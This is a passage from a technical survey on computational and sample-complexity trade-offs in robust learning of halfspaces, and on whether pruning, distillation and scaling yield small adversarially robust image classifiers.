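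The algorithm builds on online learning, in which a learner receives examples one at a time and updates its halfspace after each mistake. If some halfspace has margin γ on all the examples, a known online learner falls short of margin (1 − ν)γ on at most M of them, regardless of their order. M is on the order of 1/(ν²γ²) for L2 and log d/(ν²γ²) for L∞.

In the agnostic setting, some training examples contradict the best halfspace, and feeding them to the online learner would mislead it. The algorithm guesses which examples to trust:

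1. Run the online learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first, to get a halfspace.
2. Collect the training examples on which this halfspace makes a robust error. If there are none, return it. Otherwise, return it with probability 1/2.
3. If the algorithm has not stopped, add a random one of these examples to the list and go back to step 1, for at most M + 1 rounds.

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the best halfspace makes 100 errors on the training set. If the current halfspace makes more than 110, at least 11 of them are on examples that the best halfspace gets right. An error picked at random is therefore one of these with probability about 10% or more. If every pick is one of these, the best halfspace gets every example on the list right. Each added example is one the online learner got wrong, so in this case at most M are added before it finds an acceptable halfspace.

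Every choice in a run is good with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1), so the learner repeats the procedure about (4/δ)^(M+1) times and keeps the best result. With δ = 0.1 and M = 100, that is about 10^162 repetitions, so the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. For L2, however, its running time is polynomial in d for any fixed γ, δ and ν, with an exponent that does not depend on γ.

For constant δ and ν, the running time is 2^O(1/γ²)·poly(d/ε) for L2 and d^O(1/γ²)·poly(1/ε) for L∞. The same three researchers had nearly reached the L2 bound a year earlier with a more complicated method, in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019).

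### Why a proper learner should need this long

The lower bounds encode hard selection problems as halfspace problems. One such problem is finding a k-clique, a set of k vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other. Each vertex gets a coordinate, and the intended weight vector has weight 1/√k on the k chosen vertices and 0 elsewhere. Each pair of vertices without an edge gets an example with 1/√2 in their two positions. Its score is 1/√(2k) if one of the two vertices is chosen and twice that if both are. A cut-off between the two values rules out choosing both and leaves a margin on the order of 1/√k. A margin of 0.1 therefore corresponds to choosing 100 vertices, up to a constant factor.

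To rule out approximate learners as well, the 2019 proof starts from a gap problem. Each formula is an AND of three-literal clauses, and the task is to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. The number of items is now the number of variables n, so γ is about 1/√n. A proper learner that ran in time 2^((1/γ)^1.99) would solve the gap problem in roughly 2^(n^0.995) time. Assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that a proper learner needs time 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))) to come within any constant factor of OPT.

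The 2020 paper proves a sharper bound for L∞, assuming Gap-ETH, the hypothesis that no subexponential algorithm solves the gap problem. For some small constant ν, no proper learner with error 1.5·OPT + ε runs in time f(1/γ)·d^o(1/γ²)·poly(1/ε) for any function f.

Both hypotheses are now known to be false. The earlier OpenAI algorithm runs in time 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes ETH with a computer-checked proof. Any algorithm that decides satisfiability also solves the gap problem, so these algorithms refute Gap-ETH too. By late November there was a simpler refutation, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

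The lower bounds may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out about the consequences of ETH in general in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The L2 bound also has a replacement assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm solves formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis because they save less than any fixed power of n in the exponent.

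Brunner and colleagues prove that the gap problem is still hard under this weaker hypothesis, and that it is also hard for randomized algorithms if the hypothesis covers them. The 2019 proof needs only that the gap problem takes nearly exponential time, so its bound of 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))) should still hold.

The L∞ bound is affected more. It excludes even very small savings in the exponent, whereas the Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes only savings by a fixed power. The 2020 paper also used this bound to conclude that L∞ robustness is provably harder for proper learners than L2 robustness. The known algorithms still show this gap, but the proof that it is unavoidable no longer has a valid premise.

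Two further lower bounds in the 2019 paper do not depend on ETH. The clique construction shows that a proper learner with error OPT + ε cannot run in time f(1/γ)·poly(d, 1/ε) unless some algorithm finds k-cliques in time g(k) times a polynomial in the graph's size. Most researchers in the area doubt that such an algorithm exists, and the new satisfiability algorithms do not provide one. The second bound rules out a polynomial-time proper learner with error (1/γ)^c·OPT + ε for some constant c > 0. It assumes NP ≠ RP and the Sliding Scale Conjecture, a proposed strengthening of the main theorem on the hardness of approximation. Both assumptions appear to remain open. Assuming only NP ≠ RP gives a slightly weaker bound, in which the factor multiplying OPT grows more slowly than any fixed power of 1/γ.

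### The improper learners

Some learners that aren't restricted to halfspaces have a much smaller exponent. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Karthik Sridharan developed this approach in 2009 and 2010. Because the best halfspace has few scores near zero, a smooth function of ⟨w, x⟩ can replace the sign function, and a polynomial can approximate the smooth function. The polynomial is linear in products of the input's coordinates, just as a quadratic is linear in the six features above. The learner can therefore fit it by convex optimization, which is far easier than finding the halfspace with the fewest errors.

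There are too many products to list, so the learner uses a kernel, a formula that gives the inner product of two expanded inputs without writing them out. The fitted function is a weighted sum of kernel values between a new input and the training examples. Computing this sum generally requires storing those examples, so the learner's output is much larger than a halfspace.

The comparison below is for L2 with constant-factor or better approximation. It omits constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents, and the last column also omits the polynomial factors.

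| Learner | Output | Training examples | Running time | Time at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | Halfspace | 1/(ε²γ²) | 2^(1/γ²)·poly(d/ε) | 10^30 |
| Improper | Kernel function | 2^(1/γ)·poly(1/ε) | 2^(1/γ)·poly(d/ε) | 10^3 |

The omitted factors can be large. For instance, if the improper learner's exponent includes a factor of log₂(1/γ), its entry in the last column rises from 10^3 to 10^10. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their proper learner may be faster for moderate γ, but the improper learner is faster for small γ. Because 2^(1/γ) is below the lower bound for proper learners, they conclude that proper and improper learning are computationally separated.

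The separation depends on how close to the optimum the learner has to get. If it is allowed α times as many errors as the best halfspace, the exponents fall to about 1/(αγ)² for the proper learner and 1/(αγ) for the improper one. At γ = 0.1 and α = 5, these are 4 and 2.

### Is the larger classifier robust?

In the 2019 paper, the learner's ordinary error is compared with the robust error of the best halfspace, which is a weaker requirement than robust learning. This makes little difference for proper learners. As Diakonikolas and colleagues remark, their algorithms also achieve the same guarantee at margin 0.99γ, which for a halfspace means robustness at radius 0.99γ.

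The equivalence of margin and robustness does not extend to polynomials or kernel functions, which can be fragile. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives the example of the sign of the product x1·x2·…·xk, with k = 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, the product has 100 factors, and the label flips whenever one of them changes sign. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, each coordinate has a 0.8% chance of being within 0.01 of zero, so about 55% of inputs have at least one such coordinate. An adversary who moves inputs by just over 0.01 can therefore change the label of more than half of them. For a halfspace, the same adversary can change the label of at most about 0.8% of inputs. A learner would not usually return such an extreme function, but the standard guarantee for polynomial regression does not prevent it from returning a fragile one.

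The separation in the 2019 paper is not yet a separation for robust learning. The lower bound carries over, because a halfspace with low robust error also has low ordinary error. But the upper bound is missing, since it would require an improper learner that runs in time 2^(1/γ) for arbitrary distributions and returns a robust classifier. Without that, the result shows only that a larger class makes it faster to match a robust halfspace's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

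Lange and Vasilyan show how to repair the output when the inputs come from a log-concave distribution with light tails, such as the Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a cube. Their learner first fits a polynomial, constrained so that small random changes to the input rarely affect the result. It then turns the polynomial into a classifier by using four cut-offs in different regions. Finally, it smooths the classifier, much as the tolerant learner of Ashtiani and colleagues does.

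The learned classifier has ordinary error OPT + O(ε), where OPT is now the ordinary error of the best halfspace, and at most an O(r + ε) fraction of inputs lie within r of a point it labels differently. The algorithm runs in time d^Õ(1/ε²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Polynomial regression without the robustness guarantee has the same running time. No proper agnostic learner for this whole family of distributions was known to run in time 2^o(d). A larger output class thus gave the fastest known robust learner for a natural problem, but nobody had proved that a proper learner must be slower.

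### A gap that closed for Gaussian inputs

Gaussian inputs show why a missing algorithm is weak evidence. Agnostic polynomial regression has long had a running time of d^O(1/ε²), but for years no proper learner was faster than exhaustive search. The first one came in Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, with a running time of d^O(1/ε⁴) plus a term that does not depend on d. In May 2026, Tikhonov and Vasilyan, in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, reduced this to

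d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5).

The dependence on d now matches that of the best improper learner, and statistical query lower bounds suggest that no learner, proper or improper, can do much better. At ε = 0.1, the improvement lowers the exponent of d from on the order of 10,000 to on the order of 100. A smaller gap remains at very high accuracy, where the second term dominates. Tikhonov and Vasilyan also give the first efficient proper learner for arbitrary combinations of K halfspaces, with nearly the same dependence on d as the best improper learner.

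Their paper deals with wrong labels, not with an adversary who alters inputs. But for Gaussian inputs, a halfspace's robust error is only slightly higher than its ordinary error, because at most about a 0.8r fraction of inputs lie within distance r of any hyperplane. The learner's halfspace therefore has robust error at most OPT + ε + 0.8r, where OPT is again the lowest ordinary error of any halfspace.

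Both proper learners still use the larger class during the search. They first fit a polynomial to the data and find the few directions in which it changes most. They then discard the polynomial and search only the halfspaces whose weight vectors lie in the span of those directions. With d = 100 and a polynomial of degree 100, the intermediate model has about 9 × 10^58 coefficients, while the final one has 101 numbers. Garg and colleagues proved that on their task no efficient procedure can shrink the large model to anywhere near the size of the smallest robust one. An efficient procedure can do this for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, so the larger class helps the learner search without making the returned model larger.

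## Does a larger class cost more training examples?

The fast improper learners for halfspaces and three-term formulas have higher bounds on the number of examples they need than slower proper learners. These bounds are for particular algorithms, so they don't show that every fast learner needs that many examples.

In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that if a learner always returns a hypothesis that fits the data, chosen from a class of VC dimension d, it needs at most about (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) examples, unless δ is very small. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 5,600. They also noted that returning hypotheses from a different class can save computing time, and suggested that there may be general trade-offs between the number of examples and the effort of finding a hypothesis that fits them.

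In this upper bound, d is the VC dimension of the class from which the learner chooses. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where d is instead the VC dimension of the target class. The two bounds nearly match for a proper learner. For a learner with a much larger output class, they are far apart, and the number of examples needed could lie anywhere between them.

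### A pseudorandom table

*Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997; journal version 2000) gave the first proof that limiting a learner's running time can raise the number of examples it needs. The paper pointed out that nobody had proved this for k-term formulas.

The simplest construction uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches an n-bit seed into p bits. The possible inputs are divided into p groups of about equal size, and each seed defines a classifier that labels every input in group i with the i-th bit of the generator's output. There are at most 2^n such classifiers, so a learner with unlimited time needs at most on the order of n/ε examples. An efficient learner cannot find the seed if one-way functions exist, so it has to fill in a table of p bits from the labels it sees.

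The hard distribution puts probability 1 − 4ε on a single group and spreads the remaining 4ε evenly over all inputs. Of 0.1·p/ε examples, about 0.4p fall in the evenly spread part, so the learner sees labels from at most about 40% of the groups. The labels of the other groups look random to it, so it mislabels half of those groups. They have a total probability of about 2.4ε, so its error is about 1.2ε, which is too high.

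With n = 128, p = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound is about 920 examples for the unlimited learner and 69,000 for the table. The lower bound implies that an efficient learner needs more than 10,000, but the theorem is asymptotic and does not guarantee this figure at any particular size. An efficient learner also needs a large model here, for the same reason as in the task of Garg and colleagues.

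Another construction in the paper raises the number of examples needed without enlarging the model. A pseudorandom function with a secret seed labels half of the inputs. The labels of another quarter encode the seed, but so sparsely that few examples reveal any of it, and the code hides the seed completely from anyone who has seen only a small fraction of the codeword. An efficient learner must keep drawing examples until it has most of the codeword and can decode the seed, which lets it return a member of the target class. The remaining quarter sets the number of examples that even a learner with unlimited computation needs. Decatur and colleagues can make the ratio between the two learners' sample sizes any polynomial they choose, even when the inputs are uniformly random.

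In *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (1999), Servedio found a similar effect for a much simpler kind of classifier, the 1-decision list. This is a chain of rules, each of which tests one literal and either gives an answer or passes the input to the next rule. For one class of these lists, a learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number of examples, but a polynomial-time learner needs almost n under a standard cryptographic assumption.

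### A formula and its encoded solution

Blanc and colleagues proved a trade-off based on NP-hardness instead of cryptography. Let φ be a logical formula with n variables, and let s be its first satisfying assignment in dictionary order. An error-correcting code turns s into a codeword of cn bits, for some constant c. The classifier f_φ labels the input (φ, i) with the i-th bit of this codeword and labels every input that names a different formula 0. If φ has no satisfying assignment, f_φ labels everything 0. The target class contains one classifier f_φ for each formula φ.

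For example, let φ be

(x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x3) AND (NOT x2 OR x3).

The assignments 000, 001 and 010 all fail, so the first solution is 011. A small code that can correct one error lists the three bits of s and all their sums modulo 2:

| Position i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit of the codeword | s1 | s2 | s3 | s1 + s2 | s1 + s3 | s2 + s3 | s1 + s2 + s3 |
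| Label of (φ, i) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The VC dimension of the class is 1. No two inputs can receive all four possible labellings. If they name different formulas, no classifier labels both of them 1. If they name the same formula φ, every classifier except f_φ labels both 0, and f_φ gives them one fixed pair of labels, so at most two of the four labellings occur.

A learner with unlimited time needs only one positive example. If it sees (φ, 4) with label 1, the target must be f_φ, because every other classifier labels this input 0. The learner tries the assignments in order until it reaches 011 and then knows all seven labels. If it sees no positive example, it labels every input 0. This fails only if positive inputs have probability above ε and none appears in the sample. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 30 examples are enough for any n. The search takes up to 2^n attempts, 8 in this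 example and about 2 × 10^90 for 300 variables.

A fast learner can store the positive examples and answer 0 on everything else, without ever solving φ. Since f_φ has at most cn positive inputs, the finite-class bound shows that on the order of n/ε examples are enough.

The fast learner's model takes only a constant factor more bits to describe than the slow learner's. If the formula is described by an n-bit string, the target class has at most 2^n classifiers, and the fast learner can return at most 2^(n+cn) different ones. The finite-class bound on the number of examples is therefore of order n for both. The slow learner needs far fewer examples because the target class's VC dimension is much smaller than the logarithm of its size, but a learner has to search for the solution to benefit from that.

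### Why few examples force a slow search

Suppose a learner succeeds with m examples in time T. Blanc and colleagues show how to use it to test whether a formula φ has a solution:

1. Draw m random positions in the codeword. Their labels are unknown, because they depend on the unknown solution.
2. Try all 2^m ways to label these positions, and run the learner on each resulting training set.
3. Ask the learner's classifier for the labels of all cn positions, and decode them into an assignment.
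4. Answer yes if any of these assignments satisfies φ.

If φ has a solution, one of the guesses gives the learner a genuine training set, and the learner then probably returns a classifier with few enough errors for the decoder to correct. If φ has no solution, no assignment passes the final check, so the test has no false positives. The test takes 2^m·T steps, up to polynomial factors.

In the example, let the random positions be 2 and 5. The correct guess is that both have label 1, which fits the codewords of 011 and 110. Only 011 satisfies φ, so the learner must use the formula to choose between them. Suppose its classifier gives the labels 0101100, with one error at position 3. The decoder corrects the error and recovers 011.

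The proof covers improper learners because it uses only the classifier's answers, whatever its form or size. It does not apply to learners with many examples, because with n examples it would have to try 2^n labellings. The limit on examples avoids a barrier found in 2008 by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao, who showed that standard proof methods are unlikely to derive the hardness of improper learning from NP-hardness when the number of examples is unrestricted.

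How many examples a fast learner must use depends on the assumption:

- **RP ≠ NP.** No polynomial-time learner succeeds with on the order of log n examples. Somewhere between log n and n a fast learner might still exist.
- **The randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis.** Blanc and colleagues used this to conclude that, for some constant a > 0, no learner with an examples runs in time 2^(an). The recent satisfiability algorithms refute the hypothesis. For formulas with three-literal clauses they refute the conclusion too, because a learner with one positive example can now find the first solution in 2^o(n) time by fixing one variable at a time.
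- **Exponential hardness of some problem with p(n)-bit solutions.** The number of examples can then rise to any chosen polynomial p(n) while the VC dimension stays at 1. This assumption is harder to trust now that the Exponential Time Hypothesis has failed.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, in a form that covers randomized algorithms, can replace much of what was lost. Under it, the same calculation shows that a polynomial-time learner needs nearly L examples to learn formulas of length L.

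Blanc and colleagues also prove a version for uniformly random inputs, so the trade-off does not require an unusual distribution. In this version, the VC dimension can be as large as n, but a fast learner can need a much larger polynomial number of examples.

### Adding an adversary

These results concern ordinary error, which is robust error with U(x) = {x}, so their lower bounds also apply to any method guaranteed to learn robustly for every perturbation map.

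The trade-offs also hold when an adversary can actually change the inputs. If each input is encoded with an error-correcting code, and the adversary can change no more symbols than the decoder can repair, then a classifier that decodes the input before labeling it has a robust error equal to its ordinary error on the original task. The learner can decode its training data too, so it needs the same number of examples as on the original task. In such tasks, the need for extra examples comes entirely from the time limit, not from robustness.

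### How many examples does the task of Garg and colleagues force?

Theorem 20 gives the number of examples for an efficient robust learner as Θ((α + β)/ε). Θ normally means both an upper and a lower bound, but the proof by Garg and colleagues establishes only the upper bound, by applying the finite-class bound to the 2^(α+β) pairs of strings P and Q. Replacing the model with the training data in their other two proofs gives a lower bound.

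Each label reveals at most one bit about P, and the inputs reveal nothing, so a truly random P still has at least α/2 bits of min-entropy after α/2 examples. The same bound holds for someone with an α/2-bit model, so the rest of the proof of Theorem 21 applies unchanged. An efficient learner thus needs more than α/2 examples to bring its error below 1/3, whatever its model size. The factor 1/ε may be unnecessary. In the version with long inputs, slightly more than α examples determine P exactly.

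The learner can read every selected symbol of Q from a single unaltered training input, so it does not have to infer Q from labels. In the earlier example modulo 11, one input reveals all eight symbols. If each input reveals b bits of Q, the argument for Theorem 22 implies only that the learner needs at least on the order of β/(b·log λ) examples.

Suppose that in the earlier illustration, with α = 10,000 and β = 1,000,000, each input selects its positions at random and shows 700 bits of Q. After 25,000 examples, the learner has probably seen every bit of Q and has more than enough equations to solve for P. The finite-class bound is about 7 million examples, 280 times as many.

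Q can still account for most of the examples needed when the inputs are very short. With n = λ^0.1, α = λ^5 and β = λ^10, each input reveals only about λ^0.1 bits of Q, ignoring logarithmic factors. An efficient robust learner then needs at least about λ^9.9 examples. Without an adversary, it needs only P, and on the order of λ^5/ε examples are enough. Robustness therefore multiplies the data an efficient learner needs by nearly λ^4.9 at a fixed ε. A learner with unlimited time needs at most on the order of λ/ε examples, with or without an adversary. Hanneke and Shaeiri's finding that robustness increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor does not extend to efficient learners.

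With other parameters, a larger model does not necessarily require more examples. If n = λ^0.9, α = λ^5 and β = λ^5.5, an efficient robust learner still needs a model of about λ^5.5 bits, up to a logarithmic factor, but Q requires only about λ^4.6 examples, fewer than P already requires.

### When a larger class costs nothing

With bagging, the standard bound on training examples can rise while the number actually needed stays the same. A vote of 2,047 classifiers comes from a far larger class than its members do, and a bound based on that class could be thousands of times larger. Yet the number of examples bagging needs matches the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues for the target class, up to a constant factor. On the class where every proper learner fails, returning a vote even reduces the number of examples needed.

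The tables and strings in the cryptographic tasks contain bits that an efficient learner cannot compute and has to read from the data. The learner therefore needs roughly as many examples as the number of such bits divided by the number each example reveals. The members of a vote, by contrast, all come from the same training set.

Lower bounds based on the VC dimension can also be too pessimistic, because they allow distributions that no efficient process could generate. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of exponential VC dimension that is learnable from polynomially many examples, in polynomial time, whenever a polynomial-size circuit generates the inputs. The classifiers give arbitrary labels to a huge set of inputs and 0 to all others. A small circuit can produce only a limited number of the set's members with noticeable probability,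 so memorizing a modest sample is enough. The trade-off remains for encoded solutions, because their hard distribution draws random positions for one fixed formula, which a small circuit can do.

A larger output class can thus require more training examples, but does so only for some tasks. In the table below, each arrow leads from a slow or proper learner to a fast or improper one. The entries omit constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε and δ.

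| Task | Model size | Examples | Time | Are extra examples necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-term formulas, returned as 3-CNFs | n → n³ | n → n³ | Exponential → polynomial | Unknown |
| Halfspaces with L2 margin γ | One halfspace → a function that stores the training set | 1/γ² → 2^(1/γ) | 2^(1/γ²) → 2^(1/γ) | Unknown |
| Pseudorandom table | n → p | n → p | Exponential → polynomial | Yes, if one-way functions exist |
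| Sparsely encoded seed | No change | k → any chosen polynomial multiple of k | Exponential → polynomial | Yes, if one-way functions exist |
| Encoded solution of a formula | n → n | 1 → n | Exponential → polynomial | Yes, more than log n if RP ≠ NP |
| Garg and colleagues, no adversary | λ → α | λ → α | Exponential → polynomial | Yes, if one-way functions exist |
| Garg and colleagues, with adversary | λ → α + β | λ → between α + β/b and α + β | Exponential → polynomial | Yes, if one-way functions exist |
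| Class that defeats proper learners, with bagging | One member → N members | No number is enough → d | One call to RERM → N calls | No |

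## Are there small robust neural networks that direct training does not find?

If large networks help mainly by making robust solutions easier to find, there should be small robust networks that adversarial training of a small network does not find. Researchers can test this by training a large network and then pruning it, which removes most of its weights. If the pruned network is more robust than a directly trained network of the same size, then a small robust network exists and direct training failed to find it.

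### Pruning a wide network on MNIST

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, using small convolutional networks on MNIST. These networks slide sets of weights, called filters, across the image. A width factor w scales the number of filters and other units in each layer, so the network has about 13,000 weights at w = 1 and about 200,000 at w = 4.

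The adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training and testing both used 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the network's loss, while keeping every pixel within that limit.

The pruning method keeps two copies of the weights. It trains one copy adversarially, with a penalty for differing from the other, and then rebuilds the other from the first by setting all but the strongest filters to zero. As the copies converge, the weak filters in the trained copy shrink toward zero and can be deleted. Because the method removes whole filters, a network pruned to w = 1 has the same shape as one trained directly at w = 1.

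| Network on MNIST | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, trained directly | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| w = 2, trained directly | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| w = 4, trained directly | 98.15% | 91.38% |
| w = 8, trained directly | 98.85% | 93.51% |
| Pruned from w = 2 to w = 1 | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Pruned from w = 4 to w = 1 | 96.22% | 89.41% |
| Pruned from w = 8 to w = 1 | 97.31% | 92.16% |
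| Pruned from w = 16 to w = 1 | 96.19% | 87.79% |

The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of MNIST's test images, so the failed networks probably classify every image as a 1. Trained without an adversary, the narrowest network reaches 98.25% accuracy, but the attack then fools it every time. The pruned networks show that 13,000 weights are enough for both accuracy and robustness against this attack.

The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10 with a more modern architecture, a ResNet whose narrowest version has one sixteenth of the usual width. The adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Direct training at w = 1 reached 57.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 34.40% under attack, while pruning from w = 2 reached 64.53% and 37.90%. Pruning from w = 16 instead of w = 2 changed the accuracy under attack by only 0.09 points.

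### Restarting the small network

Ye and colleagues also tried to make direct training work on MNIST. They trained the narrowest network for 300 passes through the data, running each combination of three optimizers and seven ways of choosing the random starting weights ten times. Nineteen of the 21 combinations never exceeded 11.35% accuracy. They attribute this to small networks getting stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though some directions lead to a lower loss.

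The two exceptions both used the Adam optimizer. One averaged 19.68% on unaltered images and 19.02% under attack, and the other averaged 78.86% and 70.47%. Ye and colleagues considered both much worse than pruning, but averages over ten runs don't show how well the successful runs did. In the first case, only one run succeeded. If the other nine stayed at 11.35%, it must have reached about 94.7% on unaltered images and 88.1% under attack, close to the network pruned from w = 4. In the second case, at least eight of the ten runs must have risen above 11.35% to produce that average.

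Direct training can therefore find a small robust network on MNIST if it starts from the right weights. Restarts are also feasible, since one pass with the w = 4 network takes roughly ten times as much computation as one with the narrowest network. The 83 passes that Ye and colleagues used in their main experiment take about as much computation as three of the longer runs at w = 1. The standard recipe fails badly here, but the cause looks more like poor starting weights than a computational barrier.

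Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis for ordinary training: a large network contains a small sub-network that trains well on its own from its original starting weights. In adversarial training, Ye and colleagues got erratic results. A network with w = 2 reached 97.36% and 90.19% with starting weights inherited from w = 8, but stayed at 11.35% with weights from w = 4 or w = 16.

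*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reports that Liao and colleagues had more success in 2022, obtaining robust networks from inherited starting weights. They attributed the difference to their method, which removes individual weights instead of whole filters, over several rounds. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, cites earlier work in which such sub-networks outperformed the full network under attack with up to about 96% of the weights removed.

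### Keeping one weight in a hundred

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, pruned individual weights and let the adversarial loss decide which ones to keep:

1. Train a large network adversarially.
2. Freeze its weights and give each one an importance score. Run the network with only the highest-scoring weights, and adjust the scores to reduce the loss under attack.
3. Delete the other weights and fine-tune the rest adversarially.

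They tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a convolutional network with about 15 million weights, and used training images beyond the standard set. The unpruned network reached 82.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 51.9% under a 50-step PGD attack.

| Weights removed | HYDRA | Compact network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
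| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

At 99%, the compact network trained from scratch misclassifies most unaltered images, which suggests that training failed to fit the data at all. At 90%, HYDRA's advantage under attack is only about four points, and the initial importance scores matter as much as the large network does. With random initial scores, HYDRA did slightly worse under attack than training from scratch.

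The pruned networks are also small when measured in bits. Sehwag and colleagues rounded the remaining weights to 8 bits each and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Recording which 1% of the weights were kept takes about 8 more bits per kept weight. In total, the pruned network takes about 200 times fewer bits than the original network with 32-bit weights.

Another experiment started from a network that was trained without attacks and had 0% robust accuracy. Deleting half of its weights, without changing the others, raised its robust accuracy to 43.5%. Finding this smaller network still required a search through an enormous class, guided by the adversarial loss, to choose which of 15 million weights to keep.

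### Stronger attacks on the pruned networks

An attack can overstate robustness by missing damaging inputs. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 pruning methods and retested those with usable code under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is usually harder to withstand than PGD alone. For the methods whose published figures came from PGD, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points lower in the retest. For example, the method of Ye and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 47.00% with 93.75% of the weights removed, but it reached 43.68% in the retest, even though slightly more weights were left.

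Most of the robustness survived the stronger attacks. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without extra training images.

| Method | How it arrives at a sparse network | Robust accuracy before pruning | With 99% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Prunes a trained network and chooses how much to remove from each layer | 49.48% | 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | Swaps connections in and out during training | – | 42.02% |
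| HYDRA | Prunes a trained network by importance scores | 46.92% | 38.80% |
| Ye and colleagues | Prunes a trained network by weight size, after training with a penalty | 44.42% | 37.21% |
| RobustBird | Selects connections early in training, then trains them from the original starting weights | – | 37.08% |

HARP lost four points of robust accuracy, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.30% to 83.11%. FlyingBird came second, even though methods of its type can keep the network sparse throughout training. It removes the smallest weights and restores missing ones with large gradients, so it can try many sets of connections without first training a full network. Its ranking suggests that part of the benefit of pruning comes from being free to choose the connections.

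Piras and colleagues did not include small dense networks trained from scratch, so their benchmark confirms that sparse robust networks exist but does not show that direct training misses them. Later, *S2AP* (2025) stabilized the choice of which weights to keep, which improved HARP and HYDRA by up to 1.5 points in most of its CIFAR-10 tests that removed whole channels. But *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that when structured pruning compresses an adversarially trained ResNet-18, robustness falls much faster than ordinary accuracy, even with adversarial fine-tuning.

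### Teaching a small network with a large one

Distillation also uses a large network to obtain a small one, but the small network has its own architecture and starting weights. A small "student" learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns to each training image, such as 70% cat and 25% dog. In adversarially robust distillation, which Goldblum and colleagues introduced, the student must match the teacher's probabilities even when an attack has altered the student's input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this method as the first to distill robustness from an adversarially trained teacher.

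The student often ends up more robust than the same network after ordinary adversarial training. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains over earlier distillation methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its method attacks the student as usual but also searches near each image for a version that is no harder for the teacher to classify than the original.

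A more robust teacher often does not produce a more robust student, which is evidence against the view that the large network helps mainly by guiding the small one to a robust solution. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested many teachers and found that even the most robust ones could produce poor students. A common explanation is that the student is too small to imitate such a teacher.

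*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives another explanation, based on a theoretical analysis of two-layer networks. Some training examples contain no pattern that the student can learn. If the teacher is confident about these examples, the student memorizes their noise, which eventually outweighs the useful signal. A teacher that is uncertain about them prevents this. In experiments on real images, the teacher's uncertainty about such examples predicted the student's robustness well. On this account, distillation helps partly by reducing overfitting, which has little to do with how hard it is to find a small robust network.

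### How robustness scales with size

Pruning and distillation compare a few networks at a time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of network on CIFAR-10, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, with up to 100 million synthetic images. For a given image quality, they fitted the adversarial loss with

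L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. Within limits, more data can make up for a smaller network. Near the best size for a given budget, halving the network takes only about 10% more computation to reach the same predicted loss. Since computation is proportional to N·D, the smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images.

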